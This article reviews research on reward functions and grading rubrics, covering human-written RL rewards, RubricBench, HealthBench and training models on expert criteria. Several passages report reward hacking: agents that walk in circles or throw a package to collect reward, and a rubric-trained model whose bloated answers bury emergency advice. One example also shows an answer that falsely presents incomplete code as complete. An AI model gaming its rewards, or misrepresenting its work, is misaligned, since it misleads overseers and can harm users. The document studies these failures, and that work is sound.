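Part of Eureka's advantage may be that people are poor at writing reward functions. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, mostly graduate students, to write a reward for a simple simulated world. An agent moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. The participants chose four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

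Sixteen of the 30 participants wrote rewards that did not produce the intended behaviour in every layout. One gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best strategy under these seemingly sensible numbers is to stand at the water and drink forever.

A rough calculation shows why. In the hardest layout, the food is nine steps from the water. Even if the agent avoids thirst on the way, it earns about 2.7 points walking there and 10 while eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The round trip earns 3.7 points in 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step, while drinking earns up to 0.3 per step. Most participants had judged how good each state was by itself, but the learning algorithm adds up rewards over time.

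The participants also tuned their rewards to one learning algorithm. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easier layouts, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, a participant's rejected reward led to an average of 138,092 steps without hunger over all of training, compared with 1,031 for the submitted reward.

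In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well agents trained on them performed. They then changed only how heavily the algorithm weighted future rewards, and the new ranking had almost no correlation with the old one (0.07).

They advise defining the reward twice, first to state the real problem and then, separately, as a setting that helps a particular algorithm learn. The second reward is part of fitting the model, even though people write it and it looks like an objective. In their textbook, Sutton and Andrew Barto likewise recommend using the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how. But 97% of the participants added hints, even though every available algorithm could learn without them.

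### When the reward rises and the task is not done

Language models have improved a great deal since Eureka, but the rewards they write can still fail in familiar ways. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, write rewards for agents in simulated mazes. In one maze, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. One reward gave 0.02 points for every step forward, and the agent learned to walk in circles. It collected a high reward but finished the task only about 5% of the time. The researchers call this "reward flooding".

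In the main method, the model could revise its reward up to three times after short training runs. The table gives the share of trials in which the agent completed the task.

| Task | Reward only for finishing | Model's first attempt | After revisions | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door and goal | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| Corridor with a locked room | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
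| Gap in a lava barrier | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four connected rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

The model's revised reward worked far better than the hand-written one in the corridor. In the last two mazes, rewarding only success worked best, so the hints did more harm than good, whether a person or the model wrote them.

The revisions also relied on advice from the researchers, who had given the model a list of common mistakes in reward design, along with warnings when a training run seemed to show one. Without either, success in the corridor fell to 11.5%. With the list alone, it was 70.7%. In a later test of three models, including the much stronger Claude Opus 5, the first attempt had the same advice as the revisions, and the revisions then brought no statistically reliable improvement.

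In those mazes, a low success rate revealed the problem, but *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that did not show up in the success rate. A humanoid robot was supposed to walk to a package, stand behind it and push it to a target. With a reward from Eureka, now running on GPT-5, the robot threw the package to the target instead. The benchmark counted this as a success because it checked only where the package ended up.

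Lee and colleagues' own system had GPT-5 visually examine the robot's behaviour and revise the reward based on what it saw. On the package task, an early version of the reward led the robot to succeed every time by leaning its torso against the box. After more revisions, the robot's score for following the instructions rose from 0.30 to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka and 0.08 for the hand-written reward. Another language model, GPT-4.1, gave these scores after watching videos. The researchers wrote the instructions because the benchmark had none, so the preference for pushing over throwing came from people.

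It can be easier to recognise the right behaviour than to write a formula for it. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot dog that should trot but may earn a high reward for moving forward by pulling itself along with its front legs and dragging its hind legs.

Their system also revises rewards after a model has evaluated the robot's movement, and human judges preferred its results in 51% to 63% of comparisons with other methods. But a model's ratings of movement can be unreliable. For a canter, a model gave two older methods almost the same score, 2.78 and 2.72 out of 5, although measurements of the robot dog's footfalls put their accuracy at 0.8% and 67.8%.

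### Whether the lesson covers objectives

A supporter of Sutton could argue that these systems extend his lesson to objectives. Experts once wrote rewards by hand, and now a search often finds better ones. More computation also helps. When Lee and colleagues went from one candidate reward per round to eight, the success rate in their test rose from 20% to 100%. If models can also watch a robot and judge whether it did what someone asked, people may eventually not need to write the success measure either.

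A search still needs some way to tell which result is better. Eureka used a success measure written by people, and Lee and colleagues' system used a model's reading of instructions they had written. Google DeepMind (2020) separates the design of a learning algorithm from the design of its reward. An agent that exploits a loophole in its reward may have an excellent algorithm, and the experiments in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* showed that a stronger algorithm can make the result worse.

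Sutton's examples all had a measure of success that hardly anyone disputed, such as who won the game or which words a speaker had said. They are strong evidence that expertise in how to reach a goal can become unnecessary when results are easy to check, but they provide little evidence about how to choose the goal.

The robot experiments suggest that "writing the objective" combines two jobs, deciding on an aim and turning it into a formula that a machine can learn from. Models already write better formulas than experts on many simulated tasks. They can also do some of the work of deciding on the aim, because much human writing reflects ordinary preferences, such as not wanting anyone to throw a package. They have less evidence to use when a preference is unusual or nobody has written it down.

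Predicting people's preferences better does not resolve their disagreements about the aim. In Denver, more computation might have found a better bullet for any given set of weights, but the council would still have had to choose the weights.

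## RubricBench: criteria written by people and by models

The simulated robots' tasks had a rough measure of success, such as how far a cabinet door had opened. A request to plan a walking tour has no comparable measure, so a developer who wants to train a language model on such requests needs criteria for a good answer. Models can write these criteria in seconds. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judge decides better with criteria written by people or with its own.

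RubricBench comes close to changing only one stage, because it varies the source of the criteria but keeps the judge and the answers the same.

### How the benchmark works

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers, each pair responding to the same request. The pairs come from existing collections in which people marked the better answer. They cover general chat, detailed instructions, science and mathematics, coding, and safety.

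The researchers wanted pairs that would mislead a judge who went by appearances. They kept a pair if the request had many requirements, if the worse answer looked more impressive, or if judge models made at least two distinct reasoning errors in assessing the pair. A worse answer counted as more impressive if it was at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, had better formatting, or sounded more confident.

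Annotators then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers. Two annotators worked independently, and a senior reviewer merged their lists, keeping only the criteria both annotators agreed on. Some criteria restated the request, while others covered requirements it left implicit, such as rest breaks and accessible routes on a walking tour for elderly people.

Each judge chose between two answers with no criteria, with criteria it had written from the request, and with the human criteria. The table shows how often its choice matched the original human preference. Random guessing would match it 50% of the time.

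| Judge | No criteria | Its own criteria | Human criteria | Gain from human over own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 points |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 points |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 points |
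| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 points |

With no criteria, two judges did worse than chance, presumably because they mistook the longer or smarter-looking answer for the better one. Most judges improved only a little when they wrote their own criteria, but all of them improved a great deal with human criteria. GPT-4o-mini with human criteria easily beat Gemini-3-Pro without them.

A newer model, GPT-5.4, did no better at writing criteria. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same pairs in *Support Vector Rubrics*, and it scored 61.1% with no criteria and 60.3% with criteria it wrote itself. Stronger models have appeared since, so the gap between human-written and model-written criteria could be smaller now.

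Extra computation did not close the gap either. When Zhang and colleagues raised the number of rubrics a judge wrote for each request from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's score fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed around 57%. Having the models revise their criteria made almost no difference. Two human-written criteria per request, picked at random, raised Gemini-3-Flash's score to 75.4%. The method in *Rubricon*, which refines its criteria by testing them on sample answers, reached 59.8%, excluding close calls.

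### A request that nobody could fulfil

One user asked for Java code to convert queries from SQL, a common database language, to MongoDB, a different kind of database, and to "handle all the cases". SQL has far too many features for a short program to do this.

The human criteria required an answer to say that covering every case is unrealistic, state which cases it covers, and provide working code for those. The model's criteria required the answer to cover "all the cases" and to use particular tools, such as JSqlParser, a library the user had not mentioned.

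One answer presented a partial converter as complete. The other said that a complete converter was not feasible and proposed code for a limited set of queries. The second answer was better by the human criteria because it was honest about its limits, but it lost to the misleading answer under the model's criteria because it was incomplete.

The article describes this case inconsistently, however. In a separate discussion of judges' mistakes, the answers to the same request are a converter that will not compile and a program that compiles but has only comments where the conversion should be, and choosing the second is listed as a mistake. The example is therefore better evidence of how a checklist can reverse a verdict than of which answer should have won.

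In another case, which needs no knowledge of databases, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human-written criteria required the answer to ask for the rate. The model's criteria checked the arithmetic, so they favoured an answer that assumed 3% and calculated a total.

### What the generated criteria missed

Zhang and colleagues compared the lists of criteria from five automatic methods with lists written by people. The methods recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. The method that recovered the most started with general criteria that people had chosen.

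Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing on the human list. The researchers call this the hallucination rate, but the name is too harsh, because a sensible criterion counted as a hallucination if the annotators had not thought of it or had left it out as inessential. Some methods also wrote about 15 criteria per request, while most human lists had four to six, so many were bound to have no match. The more serious problem is that the generated lists missed many of the human criteria.

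A long list can also fail to separate two answers. Let $v_k(A)$ be 1 if answer $A$ meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it does not, and let $w_k$ be the criterion's weight. The difference between the scores of $A$ and $B$ is

$$\sum_k w_k \left[ v_k(A) - v_k(B) \right].$$

A criterion that both answers meet doesn't help a judge choose between them. If both answers to the SQL request are clear and well organised, even ten criteria about clarity won't help. Sun and colleagues think this explains much of the gap, because models tend to describe good answers in general, whereas people name the details that separate a good answer from a bad one that looks good. The annotators had not seen the answers, so they must have anticipated where an answer was likely to go wrong.

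This weakness may be hard to spot by reading the criteria. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five domain experts rated rubrics for AI agents that use websites and other software. Generated rubrics scored only 0.2 to 0.4 points below expert-designed ones on a five-point scale, and the main difference was in unusual situations, such as a website that asks the agent to prove it is human. Generated criteria may work better for agent tasks than for the tasks in RubricBench, but the ratings also measured how good the rubrics looked, while RubricBench measured whether they led to the right choice.

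### Mistakes that remain with human criteria

Even with human criteria, the judges disagreed with the original preference in at least about 15% of pairs. Zhang and colleagues had two experienced language model evaluators judge 100 of the pairs to find out how much of this disagreement came from the judges' errors.

| Who judged | With Gemini's criteria | With human criteria |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61% | 92% |
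| Gemini | 54% | 83% |

Changing the criteria made a difference of about 30 points, whoever was judging, compared with 7 to 9 points for changing the judge. The smaller difference could partly be luck, since there were so few pairs. People using model-written criteria did much worse than Gemini using human-written criteria.

Some of the judges' mistakes came from treating essential criteria as optional. One user wanted complete code to replace an existing function. The judge noted that one answer did not provide it, then chose that answer for its better explanation. In other cases, both answers met every criterion, and the judge made up a new criterion to break the tie. Marking some criteria as essential might prevent the first kind of mistake, but a tie means the human list had left something out.

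### How much the test itself explains

People supplied both the criteria and the preferences used as the correct labels, so both may reflect the same idea of a good answer. This matters less if the goal is to predict what people prefer, but it means RubricBench cannot show that the preferred answer was better, for example that following its advice would lead to less harm.

The annotators had not seen the answers, which gave some protection against fitting the criteria to the preferences. That protection may have been incomplete, because the researchers checked some of the safety and reasoning criteria against other model answers before finalising them.

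The choice of pairs probably exaggerates the gap. The researchers looked for pairs that models find difficult but not for pairs that people find difficult. If one in ten everyday comparisons were this hard, and both kinds of criteria worked equally well on the rest, a 27-point gap on the hard pairs would be a 2.7-point gap overall. Hard pairs still matter in training because a model under pressure to score well may learn to produce impressive but wrong answers that fool the judge.

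### Criteria learned from people's choices

People may not need to write the criteria themselves. Sun and colleagues started with about 36,600 pairs of answers for which people had recorded a preference. A language model used these pairs to propose criteria that would distinguish the preferred answer from the other one. The researchers then trained a weight for each criterion and repeated the process, giving extra attention to pairs that the current criteria ranked incorrectly or only narrowly ranked correctly. For each new request, the system picks six of these criteria before it sees any answers.

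With these learned criteria, none of which were written by a person, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the human preference on 82.8% of RubricBench pairs. In the same experiment, it agreed on 83.1% with the human criteria and 59.0% with its own.

People still provided the missing knowledge, but by choosing between answers, much as the Illinois pathologists helped the learning program by diagnosing plants. The system is a linear model of the kind Dawes studied, with variables proposed by a language model and weights fitted to human choices.

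Some of this success may not carry over to other subjects. The preferences came from the HelpSteer3 collection, which is also one of the sources of RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but the system could still have learned the tastes of the people who labelled both. On safety, which was not one of the collection's main categories, the learned criteria reached 83.8%, compared with 92.5% for the human criteria. The system also learned from 36,600 comparisons, which a hospital would struggle to collect from its pharmacists.

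Reusing a smaller number of human rubrics helps less. Deng, Huang and Zhao (2026), in *From Cases to Criteria*, gave a model access to 917 requests with their human criteria and tested it on 230 others. Similar requests can need different criteria. If a traveller wants a hotel for two nights at no more than 300 dollars in total, the rubric for a hotel at 300 dollars a night sets the wrong limit. A restaurant-booking rubric that counts the service charge may be more useful, because the hotel total should also include fees. Their system searches for such shared requirements. It raised accuracy from 47.1% to 53.3%, still 21.8 points below the result with human criteria.

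### Whether the annotators were domain experts

RubricBench had nine annotators, whom Zhang and colleagues describe as experts. All had experience evaluating language models, and the group included practitioners and doctoral candidates in computer science or related fields. They were domain experts on a request for database code, but probably not on most of the chat requests.

In the results for Gemini-3-Flash, the gap is not widest in technical subjects. It should be if specialist knowledge were the main reason for the gap.

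| Type of request | Its own criteria | Human criteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 74.2% | 85.5% | 11.3 points |
| Science and mathematics | 65.2% | 84.4% | 19.2 points |
| General chat | 54.4% | 82.1% | 27.7 points |
| Coding | 59.0% | 88.2% | 29.2 points |
| Safety | 25.3% | 91.3% | 66.0 points |

The gap for chat was almost as wide as for coding and wider than for science and mathematics. On safety, the model's criteria often rewarded answers for complying with requests that the annotators thought should be refused. One user asked for a lurid description of a real singer's body, and the model's checklist called for vivid detail. Deciding that a model should refuse such a request is a policy choice that takes little technical knowledge.

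The results are strong evidence that a careful person notices things these models overlooked. They do not show that a specialist notices more than other careful people, because nobody wrote a second set of human criteria for comparison.

### Dietitians, teachers and the people they help

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, did compare specialists with other people. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay users who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Everyone wrote criteria for three requests in their subject, such as advice for a woman with Crohn's disease or a hint for a student stuck on an equation. They then read three models' answers to each request and could revise or add criteria. Five language models did the same.

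For a question about breakfast cereal, a dietitian set numerical thresholds, including less than 20% of the recommended daily amount for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre. A lay user wanted every ingredient listed. A model's criterion required "a detailed assessment" of the added sugar but set no limit. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) likewise found that models failed to reproduce the clinically grounded detail of human rubrics.

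Before seeing any answers, the dietitians also wrote an average of 2.6 criteria requiring follow-up questions about what the request left out, such as a person's eating history. The lay users and the models wrote none. A pharmacist who knows to ask about non-prescription painkillers contributes in the same way.

Lay users cared more about whether they could understand and use the answer. They asked for plain language, clear layouts and food they could afford. Specialists tended to overlook presentation at first. The dietitians wrote no criteria about understandable wording before they saw the answers, but wrote an average of 4.2 afterwards.

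Reading the answers helped people find mistakes. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered potentially harmful, so she added a criterion against them, but the models did not flag the problem. The models mostly turned the content of the answers into new requirements. One model's criterion required an explanation of how refined grains relate to the glycemic index, a measure of how foods affect blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted answers to avoid the term. On the equation, a teacher wanted the hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion required a breakdown of the steps that followed.

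Seeing the answers also led all the groups to write more similar criteria, often about features the answers already had. Szymanski and colleagues therefore recommend asking specialists for criteria before they see any output, and bringing them back to look for errors if there is money for it. They think lay users can contribute during ordinary usability testing.

The advice is sensible, but the researchers only counted and classified the criteria. They did not test whether any group's criteria led to better judgments. They also used models from 2024 with very simple instructions, and a current model given careful instructions would probably write more specific criteria. The finding about follow-up questions is more persuasive, because these questions are useful and the models' nutrition criteria left them out altogether. Lay users seldom asked for them, and only after reading the answers.

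### Training on criteria written by experts

A rubric that helps a judge choose between two answers may also work as a training reward. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, using 1,000 requests and criteria written by domain experts. The researchers work at Surge AI, which sells human-made training data. Most requests were for office tasks such as business writing and scheduling, and each had 10 to 40 criteria.

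They trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on about 900 of the requests. Its reward was the share of criteria that its answer met, according to a model judge. On the remaining requests, that share rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, nearly matching a model about 60 times as large that had not had this training.

The model also improved on two outside benchmarks it had not trained on. Its success rate rose from 28.2% to 36.6% on AdvancedIF, which tests complex instructions, and from 41.1% to 51.2% on MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations. It became much better at remembering instructions from earlier in a conversation, even though every training request was a single message. The researchers suggest that tracking 19 requirements in one message takes the same skill as tracking them over many messages.

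They give several reasons why expert criteria make a good reward. A long list allows partial credit, so an answer that meets 28 of 30 criteria scores 0.93 and one that meets 15 scores 0.50, while an all-or-nothing reward would give both zero. The experts also adjusted the difficulty of the tasks so that strong models would sometimes succeed, and they tested their wording on a model judge. One criterion ruled out alliteration in a poem, and the judge flagged "his heart", so the criterion's writer defined alliteration more precisely.

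The experts read several models' answers before writing their criteria, which is the opposite of what Szymanski and colleagues recommend. Reading the answers first let them target mistakes that models make, but it risked tying the criteria too closely to those answers. Neither study tested which order gives better results.

The experiment shows that training on these criteria works, but not that experts had to write them. Mehta and colleagues did not train a second copy of the model on the same requests with criteria written by a model or by non-specialists. They compare their gain of 8.4 points on AdvancedIF with the 6.7 points gained by an earlier project that used generated criteria. That project used a different model and training method, and they call the comparison "suggestive rather than controlled". They trained their model only once, so some of the gain could be due to chance.

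Partial credit and well-chosen difficulty could improve criteria no matter who writes them. The researchers' case for experts depends more on the experts' ability to work out what a user wants. In one example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article they are reading in Spanish. A rubric based on a literal reading of the request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. The rubric's writer has to notice that the user already speaks Spanish well, which takes careful reading but no training in economics or in teaching Spanish.

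## HealthBench: physicians' checklists as a test and as a training reward

Most requests in RubricBench called for careful reading. Medicine should show more clearly what specialists add, because a careful reader with no medical training could easily miss a wrong dose. In May 2025 OpenAI released HealthBench, which uses criteria written by physicians to test how well language models answer health questions. Researchers soon began training models on the same kind of checklist.

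### How physicians built the test

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations, most of which came from language models rather than real patients. Each ends with a message for the model being tested to answer. According to *Dissecting HealthBench*, 262 physicians from 60 countries developed 48,562 criteria for judging the answers. *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

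Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, positive for things a good answer should do and negative for mistakes it should avoid. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a rival test based on clinical guidelines, objects that the physicians chose these weights without a clear rationale. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 "consensus criteria", each approved by at least two physicians, apply to many. Some of these check whether an answer clearly tells a person in an emergency to get help.

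A model judge, GPT-4.1, decides which criteria an answer meets. With $w_k$ again as a criterion's weight and $v_k$ as the verdict on it (1 or 0),

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k > 0} w_k}.$$

Suppose someone writes that a friend ate peanuts and now has a swelling throat. An invented rubric gives 10 points for saying to call an ambulance, 6 for mentioning an adrenaline injector and 4 for explaining how the friend should sit or lie. It deducts 8 points for suggesting allergy tablets first. An answer that does all four things scores $(10 + 6 + 4 - 8)/20 = 0.60$. One that says only to call an ambulance scores $10/20 = 0.50$.

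The answer with the dangerous advice wins because its other points outweigh the penalty. If the penalty were 12 points, it would score 0.40 and lose. An answer that recommends only the tablets scores −0.40 under the original weights.

### Whether the judge grades as physicians do

To check the judge, GPT-4.1, OpenAI had physicians decide whether an answer met a consensus criterion in 29,511 answer-criterion pairs. It compared their verdicts with GPT-4.1's using macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 score for "met" is high only if the judge marks as met most of the criteria that physicians did, and few others. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the F1 score for "not met".

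GPT-4.1 reached .709, and *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports .707 from an independent rerun on 3,000 of the combinations. Physicians marked 77% of the criteria as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would score about .43.

The physicians also disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that agreement ranged from 55% to 75% both between two physicians and between a physician and the model judge, so the judge did about as well as another physician would have.

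Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for the source of the disagreement. Differences in physicians' strictness explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The criterion explained 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. When a conversation was ambiguous or left out relevant information, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement more than stricter physicians would.

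The check covered only the 34 consensus criteria. Physicians also wrote thousands of criteria for single conversations. These often depend on a specific fact, and GPT-4.1 may be better or worse at applying them.

### When physicians wrote the answers

OpenAI also asked physicians to answer the questions, some unaided and some with model-written drafts they could edit. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that physicians improved on drafts from models available in September 2024, while physicians working without drafts scored lowest. By April 2025, unedited answers from OpenAI's newest models, GPT-4.1 and o3, outscored the physicians' answers.

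The *Rubricon* team also found that the physicians' answers did not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics, so it used them only as examples and dropped its plan to treat them as ideal answers. *RubricRAG* reports an average score of .37 for the physicians' answers, using a much smaller judge than GPT-4.1, which OpenAI used. In OpenAI's scoring, o3 reached .60.

One explanation is that physicians can state a standard better than they can meet it. Someone writing an answer has to remember every requirement, rather than consider them one at a time as they would when writing a checklist. Einhorn's doctors were likewise better at coding biopsies than at judging them overall. The editing results also fit this explanation, since physicians could see what the 2024 drafts lacked. But the physician who answered a question may not have been the one who wrote its criteria, so some of the lost points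 could reflect disagreement between physicians.

Lack of time is a poor explanation for physicians' scores, at least on HealthBench Professional, a later OpenAI test that gave them unlimited time and access to the web. They scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1, or 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT set up for clinicians. About a third of the conversations came from doctors trying to expose the models' weaknesses, which should have favoured the physicians.

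The criteria may also favour long answers that cover many points. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort HealthBench's criteria and found that 76.1% of the weight was on whether an answer contained something. Only 22.5% was on whether the answer avoided something or on criteria that required the judge to check whether a claim was true.

*Rubricon* gives HealthBench's question about peanuts as an example. One answer said to call emergency services immediately, not to give over-the-counter medicine, and to use an adrenaline injector if the friend had one. It scored 0.208 on the physicians' rubric. A longer answer with the same main advice, plus warning signs and an explanation of why tablets are too slow, scored 0.338, though someone whose friend is choking might prefer the shorter one.

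Physicians probably scored low in large part because their answers covered too few of the checklist items. OpenAI acknowledged that doctors rarely write chat-style replies. A doctor used to giving only the most important advice would lose points on most of these rubrics. Length alone is a weaker explanation, because physicians still trailed the best models on HealthBench Professional, which adjusts scores for length. Having other physicians compare the answers without seeing any checklist or knowing who wrote them would help distinguish poor answers from short ones.

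### Newer tests and flaws in the criteria

Scores on the original HealthBench rose quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning. In November 2026, *InclusionMed*, which combines medical tests into an index, left HealthBench out because the benchmark no longer distinguished well between the eight models the project tried.

*InclusionMed* kept HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations based on clinicians' own questions. The software company Vellum lists length-adjusted scores of 63.4% for GPT-6 Astra, 60.9% for Claude Fable 5 and 56.6% for Fable 5.1. The ten highest-ranked models in *InclusionMed*'s index all did better on communicating with patients than on clinical decisions.

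Physicians wrote the criteria for this test too, but medical knowledge does not guarantee that criteria measure answers well. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examines criteria that bundle several requirements together. If a criterion asks for "at least one of" four things, an answer that mentions one gets full credit. Splitting such criteria into separate items lowered scores by 8 to 16 points in the conversations that had them. Splitting criteria that required "all of" several things raised scores by 18.9 points, because answers could now earn partial credit. Splitting the criteria did not change the ranking of six models that answered the same questions.

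Five model judges also looked for other flaws, and by majority vote found that 89% of the conversations lacked a criterion for something the user had asked for. The judges often disagreed about individual flaws, so that figure is only a rough guide. Adding criteria is only a partial remedy. In *When Rubrics Fail* (2026), a test of whether rubrics help detect false medical claims, extra HealthBench criteria improved detection at first and then stopped helping.

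### From a checklist to a reward

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using rubrics as the reward. The model wrote 16 answers to each question. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer against every criterion, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

The training program then compared each answer with the others. If $r_j$ is the reward for answer $j$ and $\bar{r}$ is the average for the group, the answer's advantage is

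$$A_j = r_j - \bar{r},$$

which many versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. Four answers that score 0.25, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.65 have an average of 0.50. The program adjusts the model's weights to make the last two more likely and the first less likely, then moves on to new questions and repeats the process.

In a second version, the judge read the whole checklist and gave each answer a single score from 1 to 10. Physicians take no part in either training loop, so they can contribute only through the criteria or through the material a model uses to write the criteria.

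### Physicians' answers as a source of criteria

Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of using expert material. They trained on about 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, using the physicians' rubrics. The model-written rubrics in the table came from OpenAI's o3-mini, and the judge gave a single mark for the whole list of criteria.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
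|---|---|
| Imitating experts' answers | 20.4% |
| A judge's overall mark | 23.9% |
| A judge's mark after comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model's rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A model's rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |

Imitating experts' answers gave the worst result, although the test is scored with rubrics and so favours training on them. A reference answer was much more useful when a model turned it into criteria. Training on these rubrics worked about as well as training on the physicians' own, so a team might save its physicians work by asking each for one good answer instead of a weighted checklist.

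A reference answer can change what a model's rubric requires. In one example from the project's medical training data, a 65-kilogram man has dangerously acidic blood, and the question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give him in the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The model therefore made 150 an essential requirement in its rubric, whereas it might have required 780 without the reference answer.

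Reference answers may help less with better models. In a separate comparison of two models that are now old, rubrics written without reference answers led to a score of 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them and 32.4% when o3-mini did.

The researchers also removed parts of the rubrics to see which mattered. The complete rubrics led to a score of 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, but removing the labels for each criterion's importance raised it to 38.8%. The result without labels resembles Dawes's finding that equal weights work well once someone has chosen the variables and their signs. An average over 1,000 questions can still hide cases like the peanut example, where one weight decides whether dangerous advice gets the higher score.

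Removing the "pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that models write these criteria badly because writing them well requires predicting which serious mistakes another model will make, which often takes human intuition and medical knowledge. In the bicarbonate rubric, the pitfall was giving the full calculated dose without mentioning the risk of overcorrection. An answer could therefore recommend the dangerous dose and avoid the penalty by adding a warning, whereas a physician would probably have penalised the dose itself.

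Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar weakness in a large collection of automatically generated rubrics. Only 8.6% of the weight went to criteria about avoiding errors or checking facts, compared with 22.5% in HealthBench. Physicians wrote more of these criteria than models did, but far fewer than criteria for things to include.

### Rubrics that a model tests on sample answers

In *Rubricon*, GPT-5.1 writes five draft rubrics for a question, and a judge applies them to answers from a strong model and a weak one. The system keeps the draft that best separates the two. One model then writes deliberately flawed answers, another looks for the flaws, and the system adds criteria to catch them. Finally, it deletes criteria that a weak or evasive answer could meet.

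To compare these rubrics with experts' rubrics, the researchers had eight other models answer each question and ranked the answers with both sets of rubrics. *Rubricon*'s average rank correlation with the experts' rubrics across four benchmarks was .428, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The best rival method reached .393. On HealthBench alone, *Rubricon* reached .388. At that level, the two rubrics put very roughly 63 of every 100 pairs of answers in the same order, compared with 50 for guessing. Generated rubrics are evidently still a poor substitute for a physician's for ranking good answers.

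They worked better as a reward. *Rubricon*'s training experiment, which used HealthBench questions, raised the score of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, by a fifth to 0.739. After training on the rival method's rubrics, the model scored 0.708.

Two other models also graded the final answers, to check whether the lead came from using the same judge for training and testing. *Rubricon*'s lead over its rival stayed near 0.03, so it does not depend on one judge, but its absolute score fell to 0.675 with GPT-5 mini and 0.571 with Claude Sonnet 5.

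*Rubricon* does not report results for a model trained on the physicians' rubrics, so it doesn't show how much performance is lost by training on generated ones instead. It does report that one way of using expert answers failed. A model listed how other answers differed from the expert's and turned the differences into criteria, but it treated the expert's incidental choices as requirements. The paper recommends having experts review and improve the generated rubrics.

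### Higher scores for worse answers

A rubric's flaws matter more in training than in testing, because training reinforces whatever earns points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports an experiment in which two sets of physicians' criteria produced opposite results for the same model. The researchers trained the small model Qwen3-4B on automatically generated medical rubrics. They graded it on HealthBench's criteria for individual conversations and, separately, on the consensus criteria.

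| Training | Criteria for each conversation | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum of separate criteria, with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must be met together | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One mark for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups that serious mistakes can void | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The usual method, which adds up separate criteria, raised the score developers normally report but cut the other score by more than half. Two judge models given no rubric also rated the untrained model's answers better, in 66% and 94% of comparisons.

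When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for the case. One required that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in a long text. In another case, the model wrote more than 2,000 characters before saying to call emergency services.

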